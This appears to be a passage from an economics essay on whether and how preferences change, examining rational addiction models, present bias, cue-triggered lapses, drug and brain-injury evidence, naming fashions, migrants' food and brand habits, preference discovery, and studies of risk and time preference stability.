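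The theory's best-known prediction is about prices that haven't changed yet. Imagine a smoker who decides how many cigarettes a day to smoke this year, c₁, and next year, c₂. Her utility, after subtracting what she pays, is

this year: 10c₁ − c₁²/2 − p₁c₁

next year: 10c₂ − c₂²/2 − p₂c₂ + 0.5c₁c₂ − 9c₁

The term 0.5c₁c₂ represents reinforcement, since smoking more this year makes each of next year's cigarettes worth more to her. The term 9c₁ is the later harm. If she gives both years equal weight, her best choices satisfy

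c₁ = 10 − p₁ − 9 + 0.5c₂

c₂ = 10 − p₂ + 0.5c₁

With a price of 2 in both years, she smokes 4 a day this year and 10 next year. Now suppose she hears that next year's price will be 3.5. She will smoke less next year, so the habit she builds this year will be worth less to her, while the harm stays the same. Her best choices fall to 3 a day this year and 8 next year, so she cuts back this year even though this year's price is still 2. A smoker who ignored the future would smoke 8 a day this year, whatever she heard about next year's price.

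### Testing the prediction on cigarettes and milk

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested this with cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985. They estimated how this year's consumption depends on last year's, next year's and the current price. Because next year's consumption might be correlated with this year's for reasons unrelated to planning, they used next year's price to isolate the part of next year's consumption that price explains.

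The results broadly supported the theory. People smoked more when past or future prices were lower, and the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response. Becker and Murphy had earlier reported a long-run elasticity of about 0.6 from the same kind of model, which implies that a permanent 10% price rise would eventually reduce smoking by about 6%.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) then applied the standard method to Canadian data on milk, eggs and oranges as well as cigarettes. All three foods appeared to be rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

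A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose milk consumption is merely persistent, so that each year's departure from the average is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random disturbance. Nobody in this example looks ahead. But if a researcher estimates one year's consumption from the years on either side, the best weight on each neighbor is

0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.5

Next year's consumption then seems to influence this year's as strongly as last year's does. Using future prices is supposed to prevent this mistake, but Auld and Grootendorst found in simulations that false positives remain likely when consumption is highly persistent, or when demand causes even a small part of the variation in prices. They concluded that researchers often won't be able to use such data to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

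If the method would probably find addiction whether or not it was there, finding it for cigarettes is hardly any evidence that it is there. The early studies, which economists had taken as repeated confirmation, therefore provided much less evidence than you would expect from so many studies, though this doesn't show that smokers ignore the future.

Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, defended the theory with a different equation. They left out next year's consumption and tested whether next year's price affects consumption now. In their simulations, this equation didn't give false signs of foresight when consumption was merely persistent. They then applied it to the same Canadian data.

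| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price | Standard error of the price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.772 | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Only cigarettes show a clear response to the future price. The milk estimate is larger in magnitude, but it has the opposite sign and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Dragone and Raggi's result resolves the problem of milk appearing addictive, but it comes from annual figures for one country and still assumes that smokers can roughly predict next year's price.

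Gruber and Köszegi had already questioned that assumption in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001). American states raised cigarette taxes 160 times between 1973 and 1996, but legislators passed only eight of those increases at least a year in advance. Gruber and Köszegi also repeated the 1994 analysis with taxes in place of prices, and the effect of next year's tax had the wrong sign. They suspected that taxes had risen gradually in the states where smoking was falling fastest, which would link higher future taxes to lower smoking today even if no smokers were planning ahead.

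Gruber and Köszegi looked instead at the months between a tax increase becoming law and taking effect, when smokers could know about it. Sales figures were a misleading measure of smoking in those months because people stocked up. In California, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before the tax rose from 10 to 35 cents. They therefore used birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which recorded how much each mother smoked and covered about 5,300 births in a typical state and month. A tax increase that would raise the price by 10% reduced these women's smoking by about 1.8% before it took effect, or 1.5% after allowing for a separate trend in each state.

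This is better evidence of foresight than the annual studies provide, at least for new mothers over a few months. The price test can refute the view that smokers never look ahead, but it doesn't show whether their tastes are stable. The relabelling objection applies here too, since the term 0.5c₁c₂ could just as well represent a growing taste for cigarettes. A smoker who foresees the stronger taste and cares about satisfying it will respond to a future price in exactly the same way.

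### Present bias

Becker and Murphy also assumed that people carry out their plans unless something unexpected happens, but many smokers don't. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, those who had expected to quit were slightly more likely to still be smoking (74%) than those who had expected to continue (72%).

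Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's model but gave the smoker a *present bias*, an extra preference for whatever is immediate. She now maximizes

utility now + β × (δ × utility next period + δ² × utility the period after + …)

In this formula, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β is less than 1 for a present-biased person. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, she gives next year half the weight of this year, but gives next year and the year after equal weight.

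In the earlier example, such a smoker would smoke about 6.3 cigarettes a day this year. A year before, when both years were still in the future, she would have planned to smoke 4. If she hears that next year's price will rise to 3.5, she cuts down to about 5.9, so she passes the price test too. She cuts back less than the smoker without present bias, but a researcher couldn't infer much from this, because that smoker would cut back by the same amount as her if the effect of past smoking were 0.27 instead of 0.5. Gruber and Köszegi couldn't separate the two models with their data.

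Better evidence comes from people who penalize themselves for smoking. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Anyone who wants to quit might use a nicotine patch, because it makes not smoking easier. But tearing up money only makes smoking more expensive, so someone who trusted herself to follow her plan would have no reason to do it.

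The distinction greatly affects how much smoking should be taxed. If smokers are consistent planners, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. Gruber and Köszegi calculated that even modest present bias would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack, because smokers would also be harming their future selves in ways they would not have chosen in advance.

Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, later tested for present bias by including past, current and future prices in the same equation. They used a Russian survey that ran from 1994 to 2020, with about 1,000 smokers aged 21 or under and 6,400 aged 30 to 65. They found no significant present bias in either group, but the estimated yearly discount factor was 0.97 for the adults and only 0.54 for the young. At those rates, an adult gives a harm five years away 86% of the weight of an immediate one,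 while a young smoker gives it less than 5%.

If people grow more patient as they age, what they care about may have changed, and that would affect far more than smoking. The study can't establish this because it compares age groups and doesn't estimate how any one person's patience changed. It also uses next year's consumption to explain this year's, which caused trouble with milk, although data on individuals should reduce the problem.

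Whether present bias itself involves a fundamental preference change depends on how we describe the options. On Monday, a woman prefers not to smoke on Friday, but when Friday comes, she prefers to smoke. Her ranking of smoking and not smoking that Friday has reversed, without new information or a change in her tolerance. But if her fundamental preference is for pleasure *now* over health later, she has it on both days, and only the date has changed. The same problem arose with Dietrich and List's fixed ranking.

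### Lapses

In the present-bias model, the woman who smokes on Friday is doing what she wants at that moment. But she may not want to smoke even then, and her smoking may be a *lapse*, like the one the man outside the bar may have feared. Lapses are another explanation for changed behavior, besides new information, changed circumstances and changed preferences.

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, proposed that drug use among addicts is often a mistake triggered by cues. In their model, a person is in either a "cold" mode, in which she chooses what she most prefers, or a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug whatever she prefers. Cues such as the smell of a bar can switch her into the hot mode, and are more likely to do so the more she has used the drug in the past. She knows this and tries to manage it. She may also use the drug in the cold mode,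 because she sometimes prefers to.

Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, based this on how the brain learns to anticipate rewards. In experiments with monkeys, a cue came a few seconds before a reward. The animals' dopamine system responded to the reward at first, but with practice it responded to the cue instead, in proportion to the size of the reward that usually followed. Bernheim and Rangel interpret this response as a rapid forecast of pleasure. With ordinary rewards, experience corrects the forecast. Addictive drugs trigger the dopamine response directly, so the forecast climbs far above the pleasure the drugs deliver.

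No one can correct the false forecast by telling the person the facts, so the problem isn't simply false information. Bernheim and Rangel describe a heroin user who rushed out to find the drug while knowing that it was a disastrous thing to do. They also note that successful therapies teach people to avoid cues or direct their attention elsewhere, which changes their behavior without giving them any new information.

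Lapses can make attempts to quit fail even when the wish to quit never weakens. According to figures that Bernheim and Rangel cite, 41% of American smokers tried to quit in 2000 and stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. If both percentages refer to the same population, about one in nine of those who stopped lasted more than three months. A 2.4% chance of lapsing each day would be enough to produce this result, since 0.976⁹⁰ is about 0.11.

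Many American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam stopped using it after they came home, and this can be explained in more than one way. Becker and Murphy treat the war as a temporary stress that raised the demand for drugs, and left some soldiers with enough accumulated past use to remain addicted afterwards. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans relapsed less than other young addicts because they encountered fewer reminders of their drug use at home. Comparing veterans who returned to equally calm lives but had different exposure to such reminders would help decide between these explanations.

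Distinguishing a lapse from a brief change of preference is harder. Bernheim and Rangel mention that the economist George Loewenstein modeled the hot mode as the temporary use of a different utility function. They reject the idea that two sets of preferences compete for control, partly because addicts sometimes call their drug use a mistake while they are still using. That is some evidence for a lapse, though addicts may also say this because they feel torn or ashamed. If a preference is only a pattern of choices, it is hard to make sense of an act that goes against one, so anyone who believes in lapses has a reason to favor the mentalist conception.

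We also can't settle the matter by watching people guard against temptation. Like the man who stayed out of the bar, someone who takes disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink, may expect either to lapse or to have their preferences change.

### Wanting without liking

Direct interventions on the brain avoid some of these difficulties, because the cause is known and the person has learned nothing relevant from it. They also test the causal-pathway argument. Researchers still have to determine what the intervention changed, and two observations would help.

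| What changed | Worth to the person of the same felt effect | What she chooses in advance, away from cues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or other circumstances | Same as before | Whatever now best satisfies her old preferences |
| Fundamental preference | Different | Whatever satisfies her new preference |
| Frequency of lapses | Same as before | Same as before, apart from steps to avoid lapses |

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued that the brain has separate processes for "wanting" a reward and "liking" it. In experiments that Bernheim and Rangel review, researchers measured liking by the faces rats make when they taste something sweet or sour. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that receives dopamine signals, made rats work harder for a reward but did not increase their signs of pleasure. Extensive damage to the dopamine system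 left those signs intact. Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the pleasure that human amphetamine and nicotine users reported.

Berridge and Aldridge distinguish several kinds of utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and *experienced utility* is how good the outcome feels when it comes. They argue that a cue can trigger an addict's craving by raising decision utility alone.

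These findings count against tolerance as a complete explanation of addiction. In the euphoria model, people take more of a drug because each dose yields less of what they want, but in these findings the wanting grows while the pleasure from a given reward stays the same. This growing want could be a preference or an impulse that leads to lapses. The experiments on rats can't show which, because rats can't report whether they endorse what they are doing. In people, a craving looks more like a preference if it leads them to save money for the drug and arrange their week around it, and more like an impulse if it vanishes with the cue and plays no part in their plans.

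### Gambling after Parkinson's treatment

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors, and some patients then begin to gamble compulsively. Dodd, Klos and colleagues (2005) described 11 Parkinson's patients at one clinic who gambled compulsively, all of whom were taking an agonist. Seven had developed the problem within three months of starting the drug or increasing the dose.

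A larger study by Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010) covered 3,090 patients at 46 centers in the United States and Canada, 5% of whom had a gambling problem. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of four compulsive behaviors (gambling, buying, sexual behavior or binge eating), compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. The study examined patients at a single point in time and did not assign treatments at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The drug probably explains some of it, given the timing in the smaller study.

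Capital built up by past gambling is an unlikely explanation when the gambling starts within weeks of a new prescription. The drug might still have changed the patients' circumstances by making each win more thrilling. Researchers could test this by asking whether patients enjoy the same win more than before. If they don't, a changed preference or a series of lapses becomes more likely. A patient who bars himself from the casino when calm but later gambles is probably lapsing. If he happily books a trip to Las Vegas for next month, his preference seems to have changed. The gambling often stops when doctors withdraw the drug, which fits all three remaining explanations.

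### Smokers who lost the urge

Brain damage can also end an addiction. Naqvi, Rudrauf and colleagues (2007) studied 69 people who smoked when they suffered a brain injury. In 19 of them, the injury damaged the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Thirteen of these 19 quit after the injury, as did 19 of the other 50. The two groups differed much more in how they quit. Twelve people with insula damage quit easily and immediately, did not relapse and felt no further urge to smoke, compared with only four of the other 50.

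Both groups had a serious illness, which gives anyone a reason to stop smoking, so new information can't easily explain the difference between them. The damage may have changed the smokers' circumstances by removing the discomfort of going without, as if their consumption capital had been wiped out. Or it may have removed the impulses that caused them to lapse, or a desire for what cigarettes gave them.

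Someone who had been trying to quit for years and found it easy after a stroke has probably been freed from lapses or discomfort. The case for a changed preference would be stronger if someone who had enjoyed smoking and never wished to stop no longer cared to smoke after the stroke, even though a cigarette still felt just as good. Because the study relied on people's memories of how they had quit, it is better evidence that the urge disappeared than of what had caused the urge.

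### GLP-1 drugs and alcohol

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Patients began to report that they had also lost interest in alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey of 2,009 American adults, 368 of whom had used one of the drugs. Nearly half of those who drank when they started said they had cut back within three months. The survey had no comparison group, and people who are trying to lose weight have other reasons to drink less.

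The randomized trials have given mixed results. In the first, 127 patients with alcohol use disorder received a weekly injection of exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* notes that only 58 completed the trial. Exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole, but *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that brain scans showed a weaker response to alcohol cues in areas associated with reward. If cues caused most of these patients' drinking, we might have expected a clearer effect on their behavior.

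Semaglutide, a newer drug, has done somewhat better. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025) reports a nine-week trial with 48 people who were not seeking treatment. According to the review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, participants given the drug had weaker cravings than the placebo group and drank less on days when they drank, but the two groups did not differ significantly in average drinks per calendar day.

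CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (July 2026) reported that semaglutide tablets had led to fewer heavy drinking days. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes a trial in which the drug missed its main target and did not reduce how often people drank, but participants had fewer heavy drinking days and fewer alcohol-related problems. The two reports may concern the same trial, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

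This pattern gives a slight reason to doubt that the drug works mainly by preventing lapses. If cues led people to start drinking against their preferences, and semaglutide weakened the effect of those cues, we would expect fewer drinking days. Instead, people drank as often but stopped sooner, which suggests that the later drinks of an evening have become less rewarding or less pleasant. However, the first drink is a powerful cue for the second, so the drug could also be preventing lapses that begin after the first drink.

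*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial on these trials, asks whether the benefit comes from changes in the brain's response to reward, from weight loss or from aversion caused by the treatment. If alcohol now makes a person queasy, her circumstances have changed, but she may still miss the wine she used to enjoy. A change in her response to reward is more ambiguous, because she might get less pleasure from wine or care less about the same pleasure. A trial could help separate these possibilities by recording nausea and enjoyment, and asking participants on a morning without alcohol how much they would pay for an evening that felt as good as their evenings of drinking used to. If those on the drug would pay much less than those on a placebo, and this wasn't because they had more money worries or less need of cheering up, the drug would probably have changed what they want.

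## Fashion, habits and life events

People come to want different things more often after ordinary experiences, such as moving house or trying a new food, than because of a prescription or a stroke, but the cause is then harder to isolate. Suppose a woman who has always refused olives starts eating them at 30. She may have tried one and found that it has a saltiness she has always liked, so she learned of a new way to satisfy an old taste. Repeated tasting may have trained her palate, so that each olive now gives her more of a pleasure she always wanted, which is a change in circumstances. Or she may have disliked bitterness for its own sake and come to like it, which would be a fundamental preference change.

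### First names

Stigler and Becker explained fashion as the pursuit of social distinction by people whose tastes stay fixed. First names are a good test of this explanation because they cost parents nothing, hardly anyone advertises them and few are more useful than others. The sociologist Stanley Lieberson studied them in *A Matter of Taste* (2000). Postrel's *How can the marketplace gauge fashions* describes how once-popular names come to seem tired while old ones like Emily regain their charm, with no industry directing the change. Lieberson looked for the causes largely in what Times Higher Education's *Cressida reveals all before you meet her* calls the "internal mechanisms" of culture, by which tastes shift in reaction to earlier tastes. He also warned that it is "fairly easy to account for almost any taste" by pointing to some feature of society.

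Stigler and Becker's account of fashion fits names only in part. They expected fashion to favor things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, but a name lasts a lifetime. And because names are free, parents can't outspend their neighbors and can gain distinction only by choosing early what others will later admire. If parents want distinction, the ones whom others imitate should be the first to adopt a name and to abandon it.

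The marketing researcher Hema Yoganarasimhan found roughly this pattern in American records. Of the names that reached the top 50 after 1940, more than 80% rose and fell at least once, and about 30% did so at least twice. States with more educated populations both adopted and dropped new names earlier. 71% of popular names peaked earlier in Colorado, a highly educated state, than in West Virginia. Wealthier states did not lead, and according to UC Davis, she found that celebrities and religion weren't major influences either. Adoption in the most educated states also encouraged adoption elsewhere, whereas adoption in the least educated states discouraged it, even after she allowed for how common the name already was. Love of novelty alone wouldn't explain that difference, because a name is equally common whoever uses it.

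This is good evidence for distinction, though it concerns states rather than individual parents. Someone who believes that tastes change could reply that parents come to dislike the sound of a name once they associate it with people they look down on. But the distinction theory predicts who will move first, while this reply can explain the order only after the fact.

*The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) presents a theory of changing taste in which people copy each other's preferences as well as each other's choices. At first, many people like a style that few have adopted, so it spreads. Once it is common, the most influential people are those who have the style but don't much care for it. They seldom copy anyone, so they keep displaying the same choices, and other people pick up their indifference. Liking for the style fades, and then the style itself declines.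 The theory predicts that a style many people like at the start will both rise and fall quickly.

Acerbi and colleagues simulated this model and two others. In one, people copied each other at random. In the other, people copied those of higher status and dropped any style they shared with someone of lower status. The researchers then checked which models reproduced two patterns found in records of American names and dog breeds.

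| Model | A few styles very common, most rare | Styles that rise fast also fall fast |
|---|---|---|
| Copied preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Random copying | Yes | No |
| Pursuit of status | No | Yes |

The status model failed on the first pattern because high-status people in the model abandon any style as soon as it becomes common, so no name could stay popular for as long as Mary or John did. Acerbi and colleagues accept that a more elaborate status model might do better, and their own model doesn't explain why educated states should lead. Distinction therefore better predicts who moves first, while copied preferences better predict the shape of the popularity curves. A fair comparison would test both theories on both questions.

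Some experimental evidence suggests that people adopt each other's preferences. In *Preference conformism*, Fatas, Hargreaves Heap and Rojo Arjona (2018) designed an experiment to rule out other reasons for behaving alike, and still found that preferences became more similar, though more for some participants than others. But a copied preference is not necessarily fundamental. A father who starts to like the name Sophia because he trusts his sister's judgment has a derived preference, and he may lose it if he stops trusting her.

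Beliefs also contribute to a name's decline. The magazine Discover describes research by Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens, who found that expecting parents were less likely to choose names whose popularity had recently risen fastest, mostly because they thought these names were short-lived fads. Once the researchers adjusted for that belief, a rapid rise no longer made a name less attractive. If a couple wanted a name that would age well and dropped Madison after seeing how fast it was spreading, their belief about the name would have changed while their fundamental preferences stayed the same.

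Neuroscience News' *What's in a Name?* reports that in the United States, France, Norway and the Netherlands, the more common a name is, the more slowly its popularity tends to grow. We would expect this pattern whether parents want distinctive names, like novelty, or tire of names they hear too often.

### Brands and food after a move

People who move to another region leave behind their old shops, prices and advertising, but keep the effects of their past experience. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) uses such moves to study purchases of packaged goods in the United States. When people moved between states, about 60% of the gap in brand purchases between their old and new states closed at once. The other 40% took more than 20 years to shrink by half.

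If a coffee brand had 60% of the market in one state and 40% in another, people who moved from the first to the second would, on average, immediately cut the brand's share of their purchases from 60% to 48%. Twenty years later, the share would still be above 44%.

The immediate drop is easy to explain by circumstances, since newcomers face different prices and find different products on the shelves. The slow part depends on their history. If half of it took exactly 20 years to disappear, then

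gap next year = 0.966 × gap this year

because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. As with heroin, two descriptions fit the same purchases. Either a coffee drinker's consumption capital for her old brand wears off by 3.4% a year, or a taste that she acquired by drinking it fades at that rate.

A blind tasting could help. If she enjoys her old brand more even when she doesn't know which cup it's in, her palate has probably adapted to it, though we would still have to ask whether the adaptation gives her more of something she always wanted. If she can't tell the cups apart, her preference comes from her beliefs about the brand or her attachment to it rather than a trained palate.

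People can keep their food habits even when this leaves them with less to eat. During the Bengal famine of 1943, the authorities sent wheat and millet to people who were used to rice, and an official commission later found wheat spoiling in grain stores because so few people wanted it. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, measured the calories people give up for such preferences, using surveys of 240,040 Indian households from the 1980s. About 6% of the households included a husband or wife who had moved from another state. Atkin compared these households with neighbors who faced the same prices and spent a similar amount on food.

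On average, the migrants got 1.6% fewer calories. The gap was 3.2% for households whose home state's usual foods were worse value than the local diet, and 7.2% for those among them in which both husband and wife had migrated. In this last group, the median intake was 2,156 calories per person per day, and Atkin estimated that it would have been 2,317 if they had shared their neighbors' tastes. The gap was still about 5% for households in this group that were far below the official calorie norms.

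Perhaps the migrants didn't know what was cheap locally, or didn't know how to cook it. Atkin found several reasons to doubt this:

- Migrants who had arrived at least 20 years earlier still consumed 1.7% fewer calories if their home foods were poor value.
- The gap was larger, not smaller, in households whose head could read.
- Women usually bought and cooked the food, so missing knowledge or skills should have mattered most when the wife was the migrant. But among households whose home foods were poor value, the gap was 1.9% when only the wife had migrated and 3.3% when only the husband had.

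The comparison of husbands and wives counts against both information and cooking skill as explanations. It suggests that what the husband liked to eat mattered, and that he had more say. But it doesn't rule out consumption capital in the husband himself. A man raised on rice may have learned to appreciate differences in its texture that a wheat eater misses, and so get more pleasure from each rupee he spends on it. Atkin (2012), in *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India*, instead describes tastes themselves as evolving to favor the foods people ate as children. We can't tell from the purchases and calories which description is right, for the same reason as with the coffee.

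### Discovering tastes by trying things

A newcomer might keep buying her old brand for the simpler reason that she has never tried the local one and wrongly expects to dislike it. Economists call the process of learning what you like *preference discovery*. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's *Preference Discovery* (2018) models a person who has fixed tastes from birth but learns how much she likes each thing only by consuming it, and examines which tastes she would never learn.

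When a shopper tries something unfamiliar, she gives up something she already knows she likes. Suppose she expects an unfamiliar vegetable to be worth 10 less to her, on average, than her usual one, but there is a one in four chance that it will be worth 8 more. She will buy it again only if it turns out to be better, and then she gains 8 each time, so her expected gain per future occasion is 2. Trying it is therefore worth the initial loss of 10 only if she will have more than five future occasions to buy it. She has less reason to try it if her future is shorter or the vegetable is available less often.

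A person who overestimates how much she will like a food will buy it and discover her mistake, but if she underestimates it, she may never try it. The mistakes she doesn't correct are therefore mostly underestimates, and her choices can settle into a regular pattern before she has found what she would like best.

Delaney and colleagues tested the theory online with 646 people, who spent a small budget on invented fruits in each of 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed 50 to 80 points to the participant, and the researchers converted the points into money. Participants started with an inaccurate guess at each fruit's value and learned the true value by buying one unit. They could also always buy "bread", which they knew was worth 65 points.

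| Result by the last round | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried every good | 16% | 50% |
| Had tried every good worth more than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Had tried every good that looked better than bread, but missed one that was better | 35% | 33% |
| Average earnings, as a share of the maximum possible | 85% | 90% |

The people in the third row matter most for the theory because they had no untried fruit left that looked better than bread, so their choices could have stayed the same forever while they missed something they would have preferred. More time didn't significantly reduce the size of this group. Participants were also less careful than the person in the theory. In 21% of choices, they bought a good they knew was worth less than another on offer, though the difference was usually small.

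Because the researchers fixed the values, every change in a participant's choices had to come from learning, deliberate experimentation or error. The results show that people can reverse their choices without changing their tastes, and can choose consistently without knowing their tastes. They don't show how often this happens outside the experiment, where eating something may change how much a person likes it.

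Free samples would help to show whether people are discovering a taste they already had or forming a new one. In the theory, trying a product properly once is enough to discover whether you like it. So if migrants buy their old brand of coffee because they have never tried the local one, a few free cups should close much of the gap between them and locals. If liking grows with repeated exposure, the gap should close gradually, even among people who tried the local coffee in their first week. Coffee is cheap and easy to find, so most newcomers are rather unlikely to go 20 years without trying the local brand.

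### Experiences that teach and transform

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Tasting durian for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like, but usually changes little else in her life. Having a child may also change what a parent cares about. A woman can read about parenthood and look after her nephews, but on Paul's view she can't know what having her own child will be like until she has one, and she may then care less about her career or her friends than she does now.

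Paul concluded that such a woman can't choose rationally in the usual way, by imagining each future and asking how much she would value it. She can't imagine one of the futures well enough, and living through it might change the standard she would judge it by.

One reply is that people often have to choose without knowing how much they will like the result, and that they can rely on the reports of others. Suppose three in four parents who resembled her beforehand rate their lives as parents at 20, and one in four at −10, compared with 0 for staying childless. Her expected value is then

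0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (−10) = 12.5

and she should have a child. Paul objected that this would mean making one of the most personal decisions of her life by setting aside her own view of what her future would be like.

The calculation also depends on whether parenthood changed these people's preferences. If it only taught them what being a parent is like, their ratings are good evidence of how well parenthood would satisfy her current tastes. If it also gave them new preferences, a rating of 20 partly reflects how much they value things that they didn't value before and that she doesn't value now. A survey that asks parents only how satisfied they are can't distinguish these cases.

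The test suggested for the careers adviser's student, telling her what better-informed people know, is also less useful here, because the most important information about parenthood may be impossible to pass on. If the woman stays unmoved by what parents say, that may be because she can't grasp what they know or because she doesn't want what they have come to want.

Parents sometimes say they never knew how much they would love having children. A parent who had long wanted a close attachment may have discovered that having a child satisfies that wish. The case for a new fundamental preference is stronger when a parent had no such wish, felt nothing was missing, and now cares about her child for the child's own sake.

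### Repeated measurements of risk and patience

Researchers can also measure the same people's preferences more than once. They have done this most often for *risk preferences*, such as whether someone would take $40 for certain or toss a coin for $100, and *time preferences*, such as how much extra money someone would require if a payment came a month later.

The results fall between perfect stability and constant change. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (2018), Schildberg-Hörisch reviewed the evidence and concluded that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not stable enough to fit the assumption that they never change. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found both time and risk preferences "remarkably stable over time", though the measures revealed little about people's decisions outside finance. In *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), Meier and Sprenger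 followed about 1,400 people for two years and found that the overall distribution of patience hardly changed, although some individuals' answers did.

Schildberg-Hörisch notes that psychologists call a trait stable if people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone became equally more cautious between 30 and 60, caution would count as stable in this sense, because the most cautious people at 30 would still be the most cautious at 60. Stigler and Becker's claim is about each person's own preferences, so such a change would be evidence against it unless something other than a change in preferences explained the growing caution.

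How stable preferences appear also depends on how they are measured. University of Basel's *Risk Preference* reports that, over periods of up to a decade, people's self-reported willingness to take risks in general was considerably more stable than their choices between monetary lotteries. This may be because a single lottery choice is a noisy measure. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.6 when people take it twice on the same day, and at 0.5 when they take it a year apart. The underlying preferences would then correlate at about 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, over the year, and most of the apparent instability would be measurement error. But self-reports might also overstate stability, if people who think of themselves as cautious keep saying so without checking whether it is still true.

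Someone's choices between lotteries can really change while their fundamental preferences stay the same. Suppose a tenant can either take $40 for certain or toss a coin for a chance at $100. If she will lose her home unless she finds $40 by tomorrow, she should take the $40. Next month, with her rent paid, she might choose the coin toss. Her attitude to risk has changed by the usual measure, but she has wanted a home and some spare money all along.

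Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation*, tried to test Stigler and Becker's framework by changing people's circumstances at random. They studied 121 women from poor neighborhoods of Delhi who had applied for a six-month tailoring course. A public lottery gave places to 82 of them. The course raised their monthly income by 150% relative to the women who missed out. Before the lottery and five months after the course ended, each woman decided how much of 50 rupees to stake on an even chance of quadrupling it. She also chose between a fixed rate for filling bags with beans and competing against another woman for a higher rate.

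Neither group's willingness to take risks or to compete changed significantly. The average risk aversion score started at 0.76, then rose by 0.15 for the trained women and 0.09 for the untrained women. The researchers took this as support for stable preferences. But under their reading of Stigler and Becker, only a change in the untrained group could have counted against the theory, because the researchers could have attributed a change in the trained group to the women's new circumstances.

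The untrained group had only 39 members, and their individual scores fluctuated a lot. Given that variation, the true average change could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the study could have missed a rise equal to half the starting level. The study is better evidence that people's tastes differ, since the women's choices varied widely even after the researchers accounted for age, schooling, marriage and household income.

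The women's predictions did become more accurate in both groups. At first, they expected to fill 2.9 times as many bags as they managed, on average, and a year later 2.2 times as many. They probably learned from doing the task the first time, which makes this a change in belief.

### Crisis, communism and war

Larger shocks might alter preferences even though a tailoring course did not. In *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2018), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the survey answers of several hundred clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients had become substantially more averse to risk, including those who hadn't lost money. Because the survey asked about a gamble with stated odds, gloomier forecasts for the stock market can't directly explain the change. The economists also found that changes in wealth and expected income didn't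 explain it, and suggested fear as the cause. In their separate experiment, people who had just watched a scene from a horror film took fewer risks.

Losing money does not seem to be enough by itself to make people more risk averse. Dorlöchter and Amann, in *Risk preferences and economic shocks*, imposed a loss on participants in an experiment while holding their expectations about risk and return fixed, and found no increase in risk aversion. This is compatible with the Italian result, because a loss in an experiment is much less frightening than a banking crisis. If fear is responsible, a temporary change in what is salient to someone could explain caution that fades as the fear subsides, but caution that remains years after she feels safe would be harder to explain that way.

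Political systems last longer than crises and might have deeper effects. Germany's division exposed people with a shared history to different systems for more than 40 years. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, uses a German household survey that reinterviews thousands of people to compare how far East and West Germans thought the state should provide for the old, sick and unemployed. After reunification, East Germans favored a larger role for the state, even after adjusting for income. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, and it shrank between 1997 and 2002. At that rate, it would take one to two generations to disappear.

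Changed beliefs could explain much of this. Someone who thinks people become poor mainly through bad luck has more reason to want state support than someone who blames lack of effort, even if both care equally about fairness and hardship. East Germans were more likely to say that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. They had also seen a state provide jobs and childcare, and may have had a better opinion of what a state could do. To find a difference in fundamental preferences, researchers would need to compare East and West Germans who agreed about the causes of poverty and about how well public programs work.

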